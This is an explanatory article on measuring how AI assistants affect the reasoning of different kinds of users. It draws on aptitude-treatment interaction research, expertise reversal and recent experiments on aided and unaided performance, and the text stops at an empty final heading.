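# How AI Assistance Affects the Reasoning of Different Kinds of Users, and How to Measure It

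## Why an average effect can hide who gains and who loses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and draft text in ordinary language. People use them for problems they used to reason through alone, such as whether an argument holds or what to do about falling sales. To find out whether this helps, researchers mostly run experiments in which everyone does the same task but only a random half of the participants get an assistant. The *average effect* is the mean outcome with AI minus the mean outcome without it, over everyone in the study. Because the assistant was assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain was caused by the assistant.

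An employer who cares only about total output needs little more than the average effect. But an assistant may help some people reason better while making others more dependent on it or more confident in their errors, and the average combines these opposite results. Educational psychologists faced the same problem long before chatbots, when they looked for teaching methods that suit some learners and not others. They call this pattern *aptitude-treatment interaction*.

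### Two imaginary assistants

In this example, people take a reasoning test with a top score of 100. Half of them are careful reasoners, who check their own steps. Without help, the careful reasoners average 70 and the others average 50. The table gives the scores of both halves with two imaginary assistants, A and B.

| | Without AI | With assistant A | With assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoners | 70 | 80 | 74 |
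| Everyone else | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 62.5 | 69.5 |
| Gap | 20 | 35 | 9 |

Assistant A raises scores by 2.5 points on average, but half its users reason worse with it than without it, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 35. Assistant B raises scores by 9.5 points on average and narrows the gap from 20 points to 9.

An assistant can have a large average effect and still make some users worse off. One that raised careful reasoners' scores from 70 to 95 and lowered everyone else's from 50 to 49 would have a larger average effect than either A or B.

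The average also depends on who is in the sample. If careful reasoners made up a third of the sample instead of half, assistant A's average effect would be zero, and with fewer of them it would be negative. Two teams could test the same assistant, find the same effects in each kind of person, and still report opposite average effects because one recruited at a selective university and the other from the general public.

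### The example as a regression

A *subgroup effect* is the mean with AI minus the mean without it, among people who share a characteristic. For assistant A, it is +10 among careful reasoners and −5 among the rest. A *moderator* is a characteristic of the user with which the effect of AI may vary. It must be fixed before the study begins, because the AI could have altered anything measured later. Clinical researchers require the same timing. *Predictors and Moderators of Internet- and Group-Based Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, a study of treatments for panic disorder, defines a moderator as a variable from before randomisation that interacts with the treatment.

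The *interaction* is the difference in AI's effect between levels of the moderator. For assistant A, it is 10 − (−5) = 15. The *gap change* is the difference between the two groups' scores with AI minus the difference without it, which is 35 − 20 = 15. The two are always equal because they subtract the same four scores in a different order.

Researchers usually estimate all this at once, with the equation

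Y = a + bT + cX + dTX

where Y is a person's score, T is 1 for people with access to AI and 0 for people without, and X is 1 for careful reasoners and 0 for everyone else. In the example the coefficients have these meanings:

- a is the mean score of the less careful group without AI, 50.
- b is the effect of AI on the less careful group: −5 with assistant A, +15 with assistant B.
- c is the gap without AI, 20.
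- d is the interaction, and so also the gap change: +15 with A, −11 with B.

The effect on careful reasoners is b + d, and the gap with AI is c + d. The average effect is b plus d times the share of careful reasoners in the sample.

b is the effect on people for whom X is zero, though people often misread it as the average effect. If X is a questionnaire score and nobody scores zero, b doesn't describe any real person. The panic disorder researchers dealt with this by subtracting the mean from each such variable before the analysis, which makes b the effect at the average value of X.

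An experiment in Argentina illustrates the equation. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. X is 1 for people who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree. Scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that lets researchers compare effects across tests, with the less educated control group set at zero. Both groups made large gains with the assistant, 1.242 SD for the less educated (b) and 0.834 SD for the more educated, so the difference between the two effects (d) is about −0.41. The gap between the groups fell from 0.548 SD (c) to 0.139 SD, about a quarter of its former size.

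A coefficient like d shows where effects differ but not why. Cruces and colleagues could randomise access to AI but not education. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the example of a drug that works better in people with one hair colour. The finding could be correct and useful for deciding whom to treat, but if hair colour is merely associated with the gene that matters, dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works. Similarly, an assistant that harms people who dislike effortful thinking might still harm them after a course taught them to enjoy it.

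### Who gains and who loses

When b and b + d are both positive, each group gains on average. If d is also positive, the group that started ahead gains more and the gap widens, which is called a *Matthew effect*. If d is negative, the gap narrows, as it did in Argentina.

When b and b + d have opposite signs, AI helps one group and harms the other. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or crossover interaction, and they treat it as the most important kind for decisions. Harm to one group is a reason to withhold a tool from that group even when the tool is cheap and plentiful, whereas a smaller gain is not. A crossover also remains under any change in the scale of measurement, but a difference in size between two gains may disappear.

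The term *crossing* comes from a graph with the type of user on the horizontal axis and one line for each condition. The line without AI runs from 50 to 70, the line with assistant A runs from 45 to 80, and the two cross. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) defines a crossover differently, as an interaction in which the group with the higher mean changes from one condition to another. The results in the table don't meet that definition, because careful reasoners have the higher mean in every column. Here, *crossing* will mean that AI helps one group and harms another, because the sign of the effect shows who loses.

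Crossing, where a treatment helps one group and harms another, has occurred in a real experiment. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a business guide. The adviser hardly changed average revenue and profit. It lowered performance by 0.09 SD, or about 8%, among owners whose firms had been doing worse than the median, and raised it by 0.19 SD, or about 15%, among the rest. The evidence for the loss (p = 0.007) is stronger than for the gain (p = 0.07). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and is more cautious about the gain, which "may have" exceeded 15%. Otis and colleagues registered the comparison in advance, so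 they are unlikely to have simply searched for a group with a bad result.

A gap between users can narrow partly or wholly because the stronger ones get worse. An assistant that lowered careful reasoners to everyone else's level and helped no one would close the gap completely. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied customer service agents whom the online retailer Alibaba had randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant raised customers' ratings on average, but ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. The gap between these groups therefore shrank by about 1.1 points, roughly a quarter of it because the best agents got worse. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that AI reduces the spread between users by 59%, both by helping people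 of low ability and by limiting how well people of high ability do. Studies that report a change in the gap should also report the effect on each group.

### Harm inside a subgroup

A subgroup effect is itself an average, so the −5 among assistant A's less careful users could mean that each of them lost five points, or that half gained 10 and half lost 20. We can't tell from the data which happened, because no one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) distinguishes a subgroup effect, which compares two means, from the *fraction negatively affected*, which is the share of individuals whom a treatment leaves worse off.

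*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives upper and lower limits on the fraction of people harmed when the outcome is either success or failure. If we treat assistant A's scores as the percentage of people who get a single question right, then overall 60% are right without AI and 62.5% with it. Anyone the AI harms must be among both the 60% who would be right without it and the 37.5% who are wrong with it, so the share harmed is between zero and 37.5%.

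Analysing the two groups separately narrows the limits. Among the less careful, the share who are right falls from 50% to 45%, so the AI must have harmed at least 5% of them, which is 2.5% of everyone. The upper limit also falls, to 35% of everyone. The range is still very wide, but the lower limit is now above zero, so the split by type of user proves that the AI harmed somebody, which the average could not do. In general, as Kallus shows, the more researchers know about their participants, the tighter the limits become.

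### Will AI level or amplify?

There are two rival expectations about the sign of d, and *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) takes its title from them.

The levelling argument is that AI supplies what weaker users lack. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, by the economist David Autor, makes a version of it, arguing that AI could let more workers make high-stakes decisions now reserved for elite experts. Cruces and colleagues explain their result similarly. In their account, a lack of practice in abstract reasoning and complex writing held less educated participants back, and the assistant compensated for it. More educated participants needed less of this help. If this explanation is right, the levelling should weaken when people work without the assistant, and it did. On follow-up questions without AI, the less educated people who had used the assistant trailed their more educated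 counterparts by 0.200 SD.

The argument that technology amplifies existing differences predates chatbots. Toyama (2011), writing about computers and phones in poor countries, argued that technology cannot substitute for missing human intent and institutional capacity, so differences in access, capacity and motivation grow when it arrives. An essay in Communications of the ACM goes further, arguing that technology often has no effect or a negative one where people lack the capability to use and support it. Applied to AI, the argument is that users have to ask sensible questions, tell good answers from bad, and notice when something is wrong, and that people who reason well already have the judgement to do this. The best evidence for it comes from Kenya, where strong and weak business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weak owners more often took up generic suggestions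 such as advertising and cutting prices, while the strong ones picked out changes that fitted their own business.

Most of the evidence from workplaces suggests that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reviews this evidence and finds that, among professional workers, AI helped the previously worse performers most, except in Kenya. It also cites some small studies of students that also point towards wider gaps. Otis and colleagues offer an explanation for the split that seems right but incomplete. In the workplace experiments, the task was narrow, so the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad and workers had little to choose between. Running a business is more open-ended, and the average owner received about two dozen suggestions and had to decide which to follow.

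If that account is right, better AI models might favour levelling, since they leave users fewer bad suggestions to weed out. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) describes a model in which improvements in AI can instead increase inequality. In it, a job consists of two tasks, each of which makes the other more valuable, and AI takes over only one. Further improvements in the AI then most benefit people who are better at the other task, so inequality rises. Because the effect on inequality can change direction as AI improves, a levelling result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

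Who appears to gain also depends on how a study defines "stronger" users. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. AI raised performance on average. Skill at eliciting, filtering and checking the model's output predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. If participants had been split by grades alone, the benefit could have looked about equal for everyone.

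### Turning habits and biases into numbers

The example relied on the term "careful reasoner", but in a real study X has to be a number. "Good epistemic habits" may mean a liking for effortful thought, a tendency to check sources, or skill at logic, and one person can have any of these without the others. "Bias" is also ambiguous. It may mean poor *calibration*, where confidence does not match how often a person is right; *overreliance*, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong; or clinging to an opinion against the evidence. An assistant might reduce one of these and worsen another. And if researchers call people careful because they did well with the AI, the finding that careful people do well with AI is true by definition.

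Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, measured "critical engagement" among 318 university students learning Python or game theory. Annotators recorded from the chat logs whether a student had tried the problem before asking, what the request was for, and how the answer changed afterwards. Students counted as critically engaged if they tried first, checked the AI's reply or corrected its mistakes, but not if they copied the answer or never opened the assistant.

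The codes are concrete enough for another team to apply. But they cannot serve as a moderator, because they record behaviour that took place after the AI was introduced and that the control group had no chance to show. Yi and colleagues instead used prior knowledge and university ranking as moderators, and fitted the same regression with its product term. All four estimates of d were positive, as the amplifying argument predicts, but none was statistically significant, and the estimates for game theory were close to zero.

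Designing a study that avoids these problems requires several decisions, roughly in the order below. The number of participants comes late because it depends on most of the earlier decisions.

1. Find out what earlier research on matching teaching to learners would predict.
2. Choose the outcomes: performance with AI, and reasoning without it.
3. Choose the differences between users that might matter, and measure them before anyone touches the AI.
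4. Separate the effect of having access from how much, and how, people use it.
5. If the subject is one on which people hold opinions, test whether the AI strengthens what they already believe.
6. Compare weak and strong performers in real work as well as in the laboratory.
7. Test whether a proposed safeguard helps the people who need it.
8. Recruit enough participants to compare groups, which takes far more people than estimating an average.
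9. Rule out statistical artefacts that look like differences between users.
10. Report the subgroup results, including the unwelcome ones, and decide what to do about them.

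## What earlier research on matching teaching to learners found

Educational psychologists have looked for aptitude-treatment interactions since the late 1950s. They found many in single experiments, but other researchers could reproduce very few. Anyone planning a study of AI can use that record to decide which moderators to test and how sceptical to be about the rest.

### Cronbach's proposal

Lee Cronbach (1957) described psychologists as divided into two groups in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Experimenters compared treatments and regarded differences between people as error, while psychologists who worked with correlations studied differences between people and regarded differences in treatment as error. Cronbach argued that neither group could say which pupils should get which kind of teaching, because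 that question involves both differences between pupils and differences in teaching.

The argument rests on what Cronbach called a payoff function, which gives a treatment's expected outcome at each level of an aptitude. Suppose we plot the functions for two treatments, with aptitude on the horizontal axis. If the lines are parallel, aptitude predicts who will do well but doesn't help us choose a treatment, because the one with the higher line is better for everyone. If the lines cross, each treatment is better for some people, so giving everyone the one with the higher average loses some of the possible gain.

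The imaginary assistant A, which helps careful reasoners and harms everyone else, is such a case. Giving it to everybody raises the average score by 2.5 points, but giving it only to the careful reasoners raises the average by 5. An experiment that reported only the average effect would lead to giving the assistant to everybody and miss the better policy of giving it only to careful reasoners.

When the moderator X is a continuous score, the effect of AI on a person is b + dX, which is zero where X = −b/d. People on one side of that point should get the assistant, and those on the other side should not. Close to the point, the estimated effect is too small to distinguish from chance. In *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by a former student, Shavelson (2009) suggests giving people in this range whichever treatment costs less.

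Cronbach's example of a real interaction was a study in Vienna by Wolfgang Böhm, who showed children a sound film while matched groups read the words of the soundtrack instead. Average comprehension hardly differed, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. If comprehension was equally spread out in both groups, we would expect a child one SD above the mean on the mental test to do about 0.47 SD better with the film, and a child one SD below the mean to do better with the text by the same amount. Cronbach couldn't explain this result, but treated it as a sign of what a combined science could find.

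He did not expect general intelligence to be much use for such decisions, because it predicts success in every subject and so should do little to distinguish between them. He thought the useful aptitudes would be quite unlike those that existing tests measured.

### What ten years of searching found

Cronbach and Richard Snow, a colleague at Stanford, spent about ten years on the search and published the results in a 1977 handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. They defined an aptitude as anything about a person that predicts success under a given treatment, including anxiety or a preference for independence.

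*Research on Aptitudes* (Snow, 1976) reported the conclusions of the handbook, which was still in press: interactions certainly existed and some replicated, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching. Cronbach later judged the evidence more harshly, and Shavelson quotes him as saying that "almost no ATI effects were confirmed by multiple studies".

Some of the most promising results concerned personality. Snow describes how Domino identified college students who did well either by working independently or by conforming to course requirements. One instructor taught four sections of introductory psychology, two in a structured style and two in a style that encouraged independence, and each kind of student did better in the matching style. Dowaliby and Schumer found that anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, while less anxious students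 learned more when the class took part. Domino replicated this result in an English course.

Even these results were hard to interpret, because nobody knew whether a "structured" course was the same as a "teacher-centred" one, or whether anxiety and conformity were measures of the same trait. Peterson then varied structure and participation separately in four high school classes totalling 94 pupils. The results roughly agreed with Domino's but complicated the finding about anxiety, and Snow conceded that the handbook's explanation had been too simple.

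Cronbach described this as a general problem in his 1975 paper, *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. If the effect of a teaching method depends on anxiety, that dependence may in turn depend on ability, and both may depend on the teacher and the subject. Cronbach compared the situation to a hall of mirrors. The number of combinations soon becomes too large for any sample to cover. Three characteristics with two levels each make eight kinds of learner, and six make 64, and researchers have to observe every kind under each treatment.

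Cronbach also thought that findings about people "decay", because a conclusion that describes present conditions well may explain little a generation later. He gave up hope of combining them into a lasting network of laws, but Shavelson still hoped for something more durable. Findings about AI assistance probably decay faster than findings about the classrooms Cronbach studied, because the treatment changes whenever a company releases a new model.

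Snow attributed part of the trouble to the studies themselves. Most were short experiments that varied a few features of teaching. They were too artificial to describe a real classroom and too loosely controlled to isolate a mental process. Cronbach and Snow recommended testing a few plausible interactions in large, long studies in real schools, and using laboratory work to learn why an aptitude matters. An hour-long experiment with a chatbot has much in common with the studies they criticised.

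The strongest interactions between teaching method and learner characteristics involved general ability, which Cronbach had expected to be of little use. Shavelson reports that students of above-average ability benefited from teaching that left them to do much of the organising and interpreting, while those below average benefited from a highly structured environment.

### The expertise reversal effect

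From the mid-1990s, researchers studying the mental effort of learning found much the same pattern for prior knowledge as for general ability. Detailed guidance helps people who know little about a subject, but as they learn more, it can stop helping or even do harm. Researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, attributes the expertise reversal effect to the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. A few unfamiliar items fill it. Experts can hold more because they treat a familiar pattern as a single item. Novices don't yet recognize these patterns, so without step-by-step guidance they have to search for a solution by trial and error, which takes up the capacity they need for learning.

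Experts already know what the guidance covers, but reconciling it with their own way of doing the task also uses mental capacity. For example, placing text inside a diagram saves a novice the effort of matching the two, while a more advanced learner may do better with the diagram alone. Learners in between may need guidance only for the unfamiliar parts of a task.

Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in a particular class of tasks, so even preschool children could be experts at folding paper. A lawyer may be an expert on contracts but a novice at reading a scatter plot, so years of schooling are only a rough substitute for testing what people know about a given task.

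A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled results from 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations (SD). Learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428 SD. The effect was strongest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies from primary schools.

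This is a large crossing interaction of 0.505 + 0.428, or about 0.93 SD. In a class with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, high support would have an average effect of only about 0.04 SD, so researchers who ignored prior knowledge would probably conclude that support makes no difference.

The figures don't show where the reversal happens. Learning and the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support both lie on a continuum, and that no exact line separates novices from experts. A study of a new task should record prior knowledge as a score and estimate the score at which the reversal happens, because it may differ between a physics course and business advice.

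### Learning styles and Project MATCH

Most other attempts at matching have done badly. The best known is the theory of learning styles, which divides people into visual, auditory and kinaesthetic learners (who supposedly learn through movement) and advises teachers to present material accordingly. Around 2000, popular guides to adapting lessons for different pupils still recommended considering learning styles.

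The theory of learning styles is useful only if visual learners learn more from pictures than from speech, and auditory learners learn more from speech than from pictures. Learning and the Brain calls the theory "thoroughly debunked", citing a 2008 review by Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork, and argues that the best format depends on the content. For example, almost everyone learns the shape of a coastline better from a map than from a description. In Cronbach's terms, the lines for the two formats are parallel. People may sincerely prefer one format, but their preference is not evidence that they learn more from it. Similarly, users' belief that they work best with a chatbot is not evidence that they do.

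Project MATCH, a trial sponsored by the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, was a much more serious attempt at matching. It began in 1989, lasted eight years and cost $27 million. It compared three treatments for alcoholism at several sites: training in coping skills, therapy to strengthen patients' motivation, and a programme introducing the ideas of Alcoholics Anonymous. The researchers stated in advance which patients they expected to do best with each treatment. The three treatments were about equally effective, and the investigators concluded that matching was unnecessary.

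The trial counts against matching because the patient characteristics were not a useful guide to who would do better with which treatment. Equal averages alone would not be enough evidence, because Böhm's film and text also had nearly equal averages. The critic Stanton Peele objected that the trial had no untreated group, so it could not show that any of the therapies beat natural recovery. That is true, but choosing among three therapies requires only a comparison among them. A more relevant worry is that the therapists had more training and supervision than most addiction counsellors. Ordinary counselling may vary more between clinics, and matching might matter more there.

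Matching people to jobs was no more successful. Cronbach and Goldine Gleser argued in the 1950s that people with different profiles would suit different jobs. Shavelson describes later research on the US armed forces in which general ability predicted performance whatever the job.

### Whether people who know more also gain more

The expertise reversal effect concerns which kind of teaching suits which learners. A separate claim is that people who already know more will learn more from almost any teaching, because they can connect new facts to what they know. If this were generally true, we might expect AI to widen gaps in knowledge wherever people use it to learn.

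Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, tested the claim on 493 studies with 126,050 participants. Knowledge before a period of learning correlated 0.53 with knowledge afterwards. Many researchers had taken such correlations as proof that prior knowledge helps people learn, but the correlation would also be high if nobody had learned anything, since everyone would keep their place in the ranking. The claim is about gains, and the correlation between initial knowledge and gains is

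r(gain) = (r·s₂ − s₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

where r is the correlation between the first and second tests, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. The sign depends only on the top line. If r is 0.53 and the spread of scores stays the same, r(gain) is about −0.48, so people who start behind gain more on average. For it to be positive, the spread would have to grow by a factor of almost 1.9.

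Raw gains are also unfair to people who start near the top of the scale, because they have little room to improve. Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore mainly used *normalised gains*, the fraction of the possible improvement that a person achieves. Moving from 80% to 90% then counts the same as moving from 0% to 50%, which may be unfair to people who start near the bottom.

Across 697 effect sizes from 69 studies, the average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gains was −0.059, not significantly different from zero. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study should fall, ran from −0.688 to 0.621. The correlations had a single peak near zero, and 37% of them lay between −0.10 and 0.10. More knowledgeable learners therefore do not always gain more, though prior knowledge can be strongly related to gains in either direction. None of these studies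 of gains randomised prior knowledge, so they cannot show what caused the strong positive and negative correlations.

Simonsmeier and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak average. Prior knowledge may help and hinder at once, because it directs attention and helps people judge whether a new claim is plausible, but also interferes with new material and keeps people attached to familiar solutions. Or there may be a threshold. Children need to understand whole numbers before they can learn fractions, but being very quick with whole numbers may not help any further. A regression that fits a single straight line to prior knowledge could miss such a threshold.

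The correlation between prior knowledge and gains varied with two features of the teaching. It tended to be positive when the teaching demanded more thought and negative when it demanded less. These two correlations differed significantly from each other, though neither quite differed significantly from zero. The correlation was also higher when the teaching included written material (0.219) than when it did not (−0.194). Because chatbots mostly produce text, this might suggest that they will widen gaps between learners. But the result about written material came from an exploratory search through many moderators, and Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicts it.

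These correlations describe who gains under one kind of teaching, but finding an interaction requires comparing two. If everyone in a study uses AI and the more knowledgeable people improve most, they might also have improved most with a textbook. The study would need a control group without AI to show whether AI changed who improves most.

### Which moderators to test

A study of AI should test few moderators, starting with prior knowledge of the task, which has the strongest support from earlier research and a plausible mechanism. General ability should come second, because it produced the strongest interactions in Cronbach and Snow's review, and their direction was similar to that for prior knowledge. Any further moderator should have a reason specific to AI for including it. For example, Anand and Idan found that skill at checking a model's output predicted who improved, whereas grades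 did not.

Researchers should write down the expected sign of each interaction before they see the data. They should also expect that most of the characteristics they test, including personality traits and preferred ways of working, will not change the effect of AI. If a team tests 20 such irrelevant characteristics separately at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" interaction is about 64%. Earlier studies often reported one striking interaction from a long list, and hardly any of these findings held up in later studies.

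### Where a chatbot differs from a teacher's support

The studies of expertise reversal gave learners support such as explanations and worked steps, but they still had to learn from it. A chatbot can do the whole task. Users who copy its answer all get the score that answer earns, whatever they know.

Suppose novices average 50 on a test without help and experts average 70. If a chatbot averages 75 and everyone copies it, both groups gain and the gap disappears, although the expertise reversal effect would lead us to expect so much help to hurt the experts. If the chatbot averages only 60, the novices gain 10 points and the experts lose 10. That loss looks like expertise reversal, but it comes from experts accepting answers worse than their own and has nothing to do with working memory. The distinction matters because the harm from accepting worse answers shrinks as models improve, while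 the harm from reconciling redundant advice may remain. One way to separate the two is to look at the questions the chatbot got right, on which experts who only defer too much should do no worse than they would without help.

Copying also changes the prediction for learning. Kalyuga calls direct guidance a "partial substitute" for the knowledge a novice lacks, and distinguishes wasted mental effort from the effort of connecting new ideas, which learning requires. Good teaching removes the wasted effort and keeps the effort of connecting ideas, but a finished answer can remove both, so the people who gain most while the chatbot is available may learn least from using it. A chatbot set up to give hints is more like a teacher's support, so the older findings should apply to it more directly.

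Chatbots also make mistakes that are hard for novices to notice. Worked examples in textbooks are normally correct, so researchers studying expertise reversal had little reason to test whether beginners could reject bad guidance. But chatbot users can usually choose how much help to take. An expert can ask for a single fact or ignore the chatbot, avoiding the redundant explanations in a fixed lesson.

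## Choosing what to measure: performance with AI and reasoning without it

Because people can copy a chatbot's answer without understanding it, a study of reasoning needs to measure at least two outcomes. *Aided performance* is how well people do while the AI is available, and *unaided performance* is how well they do once it is no longer available. The gap between two kinds of user can shrink in one and stay the same or grow in the other.

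Unaided performance can mean how well people reason immediately after they stop using the AI or what they still know weeks later. Researchers can also record whether people give up, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and what they do when the AI is wrong. Studies of opinion also measure how far beliefs move, and studies of firms measure revenue and profit.

### Different gaps in one experiment

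The Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Most experiments on AI at work recruit people from one firm or occupation, where education varies little. To learn how AI changes the gap between education groups, Cruces and colleagues recruited 520 less educated and 654 more educated adults aged 25 to 45 through survey panels. They registered the group definitions and outcomes in advance.

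The boss's email described a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and came with a report containing text, a figure and a table. Participants answered three questions about the cause and proposed a solution. Content made up two thirds of the score and writing one third. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without access to AI. They explained the root cause to the boss, who had not yet read their reply, and answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the figure and one testing memory. Participants' pay depended on both parts.

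The table gives the results in SD of the less educated control group, calculated separately for the task and the follow-up.

| | Task, AI available to half | Follow-up, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI, less educated | +1.242 | +0.171 |
| Effect of AI, more educated | +0.834 | +0.071 (not significant) |
| Gap in the control group | 0.548 | 0.300 |
| Gap in the AI group | 0.139 | 0.200 |
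| Gap change | −0.408 | −0.100 (not significant) |

Less educated people with AI far outscored more educated people without it on the task. On the follow-up, they scored lower than the more educated group (0.171 SD versus 0.300 SD), although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.131).

The best estimate is that earlier access to AI narrowed the unaided gap by a third. On the follow-up, which was taken without AI, the gap was 0.200 SD in the AI group and 0.300 SD among people who had never had the assistant. The AI group's gap was smaller on the task (0.139 SD) than on the follow-up, but this doesn't show that the gap reopened when the AI was removed, because the follow-up gap should be compared with the gap among people who took the same follow-up without earlier access.

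That estimate is very uncertain. A gap change of −0.100 with a p-value of 0.398 implies a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.33 to +0.13. The unaided gap could therefore have closed completely or grown by almost half. It is fair to say that the gap did not change significantly, but the result does not show that it stayed the same.

Gaps in SD on two different tests are also hard to compare directly. Random error in a test adds to the spread of scores, which makes a real difference look smaller in SD. If a fraction r of the variance in scores is real and the rest is noise, a true gap of D appears as D√r. For example, a true gap of 0.6 SD appears as 0.57 when r = 0.9 but only 0.42 when r = 0.5. A follow-up with three questions is probably noisier than a long written answer, which may partly explain why the control group's gap was smaller on the follow-up.

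AI saved more educated people about 1.5 minutes and less educated people about one minute, so the gap in completion time grew from 0.3 minutes to 0.8, though this change was not significant either.

### The quality of work done with AI

Performance with AI is the right outcome to measure for an employer who wants to know how good the work will be and expects the AI to stay available. On its own, though, it is weak evidence of how well the user reasons. Among the participants in Argentina who used the assistant, 64% handed in answers that included a full copy of text it had written, so the graders were partly scoring the assistant's work.

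A gap can also narrow because scores have a maximum. If both groups reach full marks with AI, the difference between them is zero, whatever they understood. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that scores with AI were still well spread out. About 13% of less educated and 21% of more educated AI users scored at least 9.75 out of 10. Most people had room to improve, but the more educated might have gained slightly more on a harder task.

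Graders may also favour text that sounds like AI, a particular worry here because the grader was a language model. Two economics students who didn't know who had used AI marked a random tenth of the answers by hand, and their marks correlated above 0.9 with the model's.

### New problems after the AI is gone

The follow-up in Argentina was about a problem participants had just worked on, so AI users could repeat what the assistant had told them. The benefit of AI appeared only on the open question about the root cause, not on the multiple-choice questions. To find out whether people can still reason without AI, researchers need to give them new problems.

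*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in the United States, that tested everyone without AI after some of them had used it. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and added a short test beforehand. In the third, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test.

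AI users did better than the control group while they had the assistant. The table shows the results on the last three problems, when nobody had the assistant.

| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

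All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but AI users could reach three by copying. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so far more of the weakest members were removed from the control group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on the test taken beforehand, which removed similar shares of both groups. The difference in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

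In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. They solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the final problems respectively, compared with 77% in the control group. The three groups may have differed from the start, so these results don't show that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. People who didn't use the assistant worked under much the same conditions as the control group but solved 12 percentage points more of the problems, probably because they were already better at fractions or more motivated. The same kind of difference could separate the people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers. The three groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it can't rule out a difference in skill.

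Liu and colleagues suggest that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable. That is plausible, but their main results show only an average loss for the whole AI group relative to the whole control group. Because these results are not broken down by starting skill, we can't tell from them whether the gap between strong and weak reasoners grew.

On a test given right after the AI is removed, AI users may do worse for reasons other than lost skill. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, while many AI users had done almost none, so the AI group may have had less practice. Suddenly losing a tool may also annoy or distract people for a few minutes. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the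 same time as the AI.

### Giving up

Persistence matters because people who stop trying also stop learning. Liu and colleagues measured it by how often people pressed a "skip" button. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that is too little time to read the text.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the share of problems solved doesn't separate giving up from getting problems wrong. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57% of the total, or 71% of those they attempted. The control group solved 82% of those they attempted, so skipping explains only part of the AI group's lower score. If people mostly skip the problems they find hardest, comparing only attempted problems understates the difference in accuracy. A study should report both the share of problems skipped and the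 share solved among those attempted.

A skip rate alone can mislead because giving up is sometimes sensible. Participants in these experiments earned a fixed fee no matter how many problems they solved, and skipping carried no penalty. Someone who skips under those conditions may work hard when the result matters. Paying for correct answers would make skipping a better sign of lost persistence.

### What remains after a week

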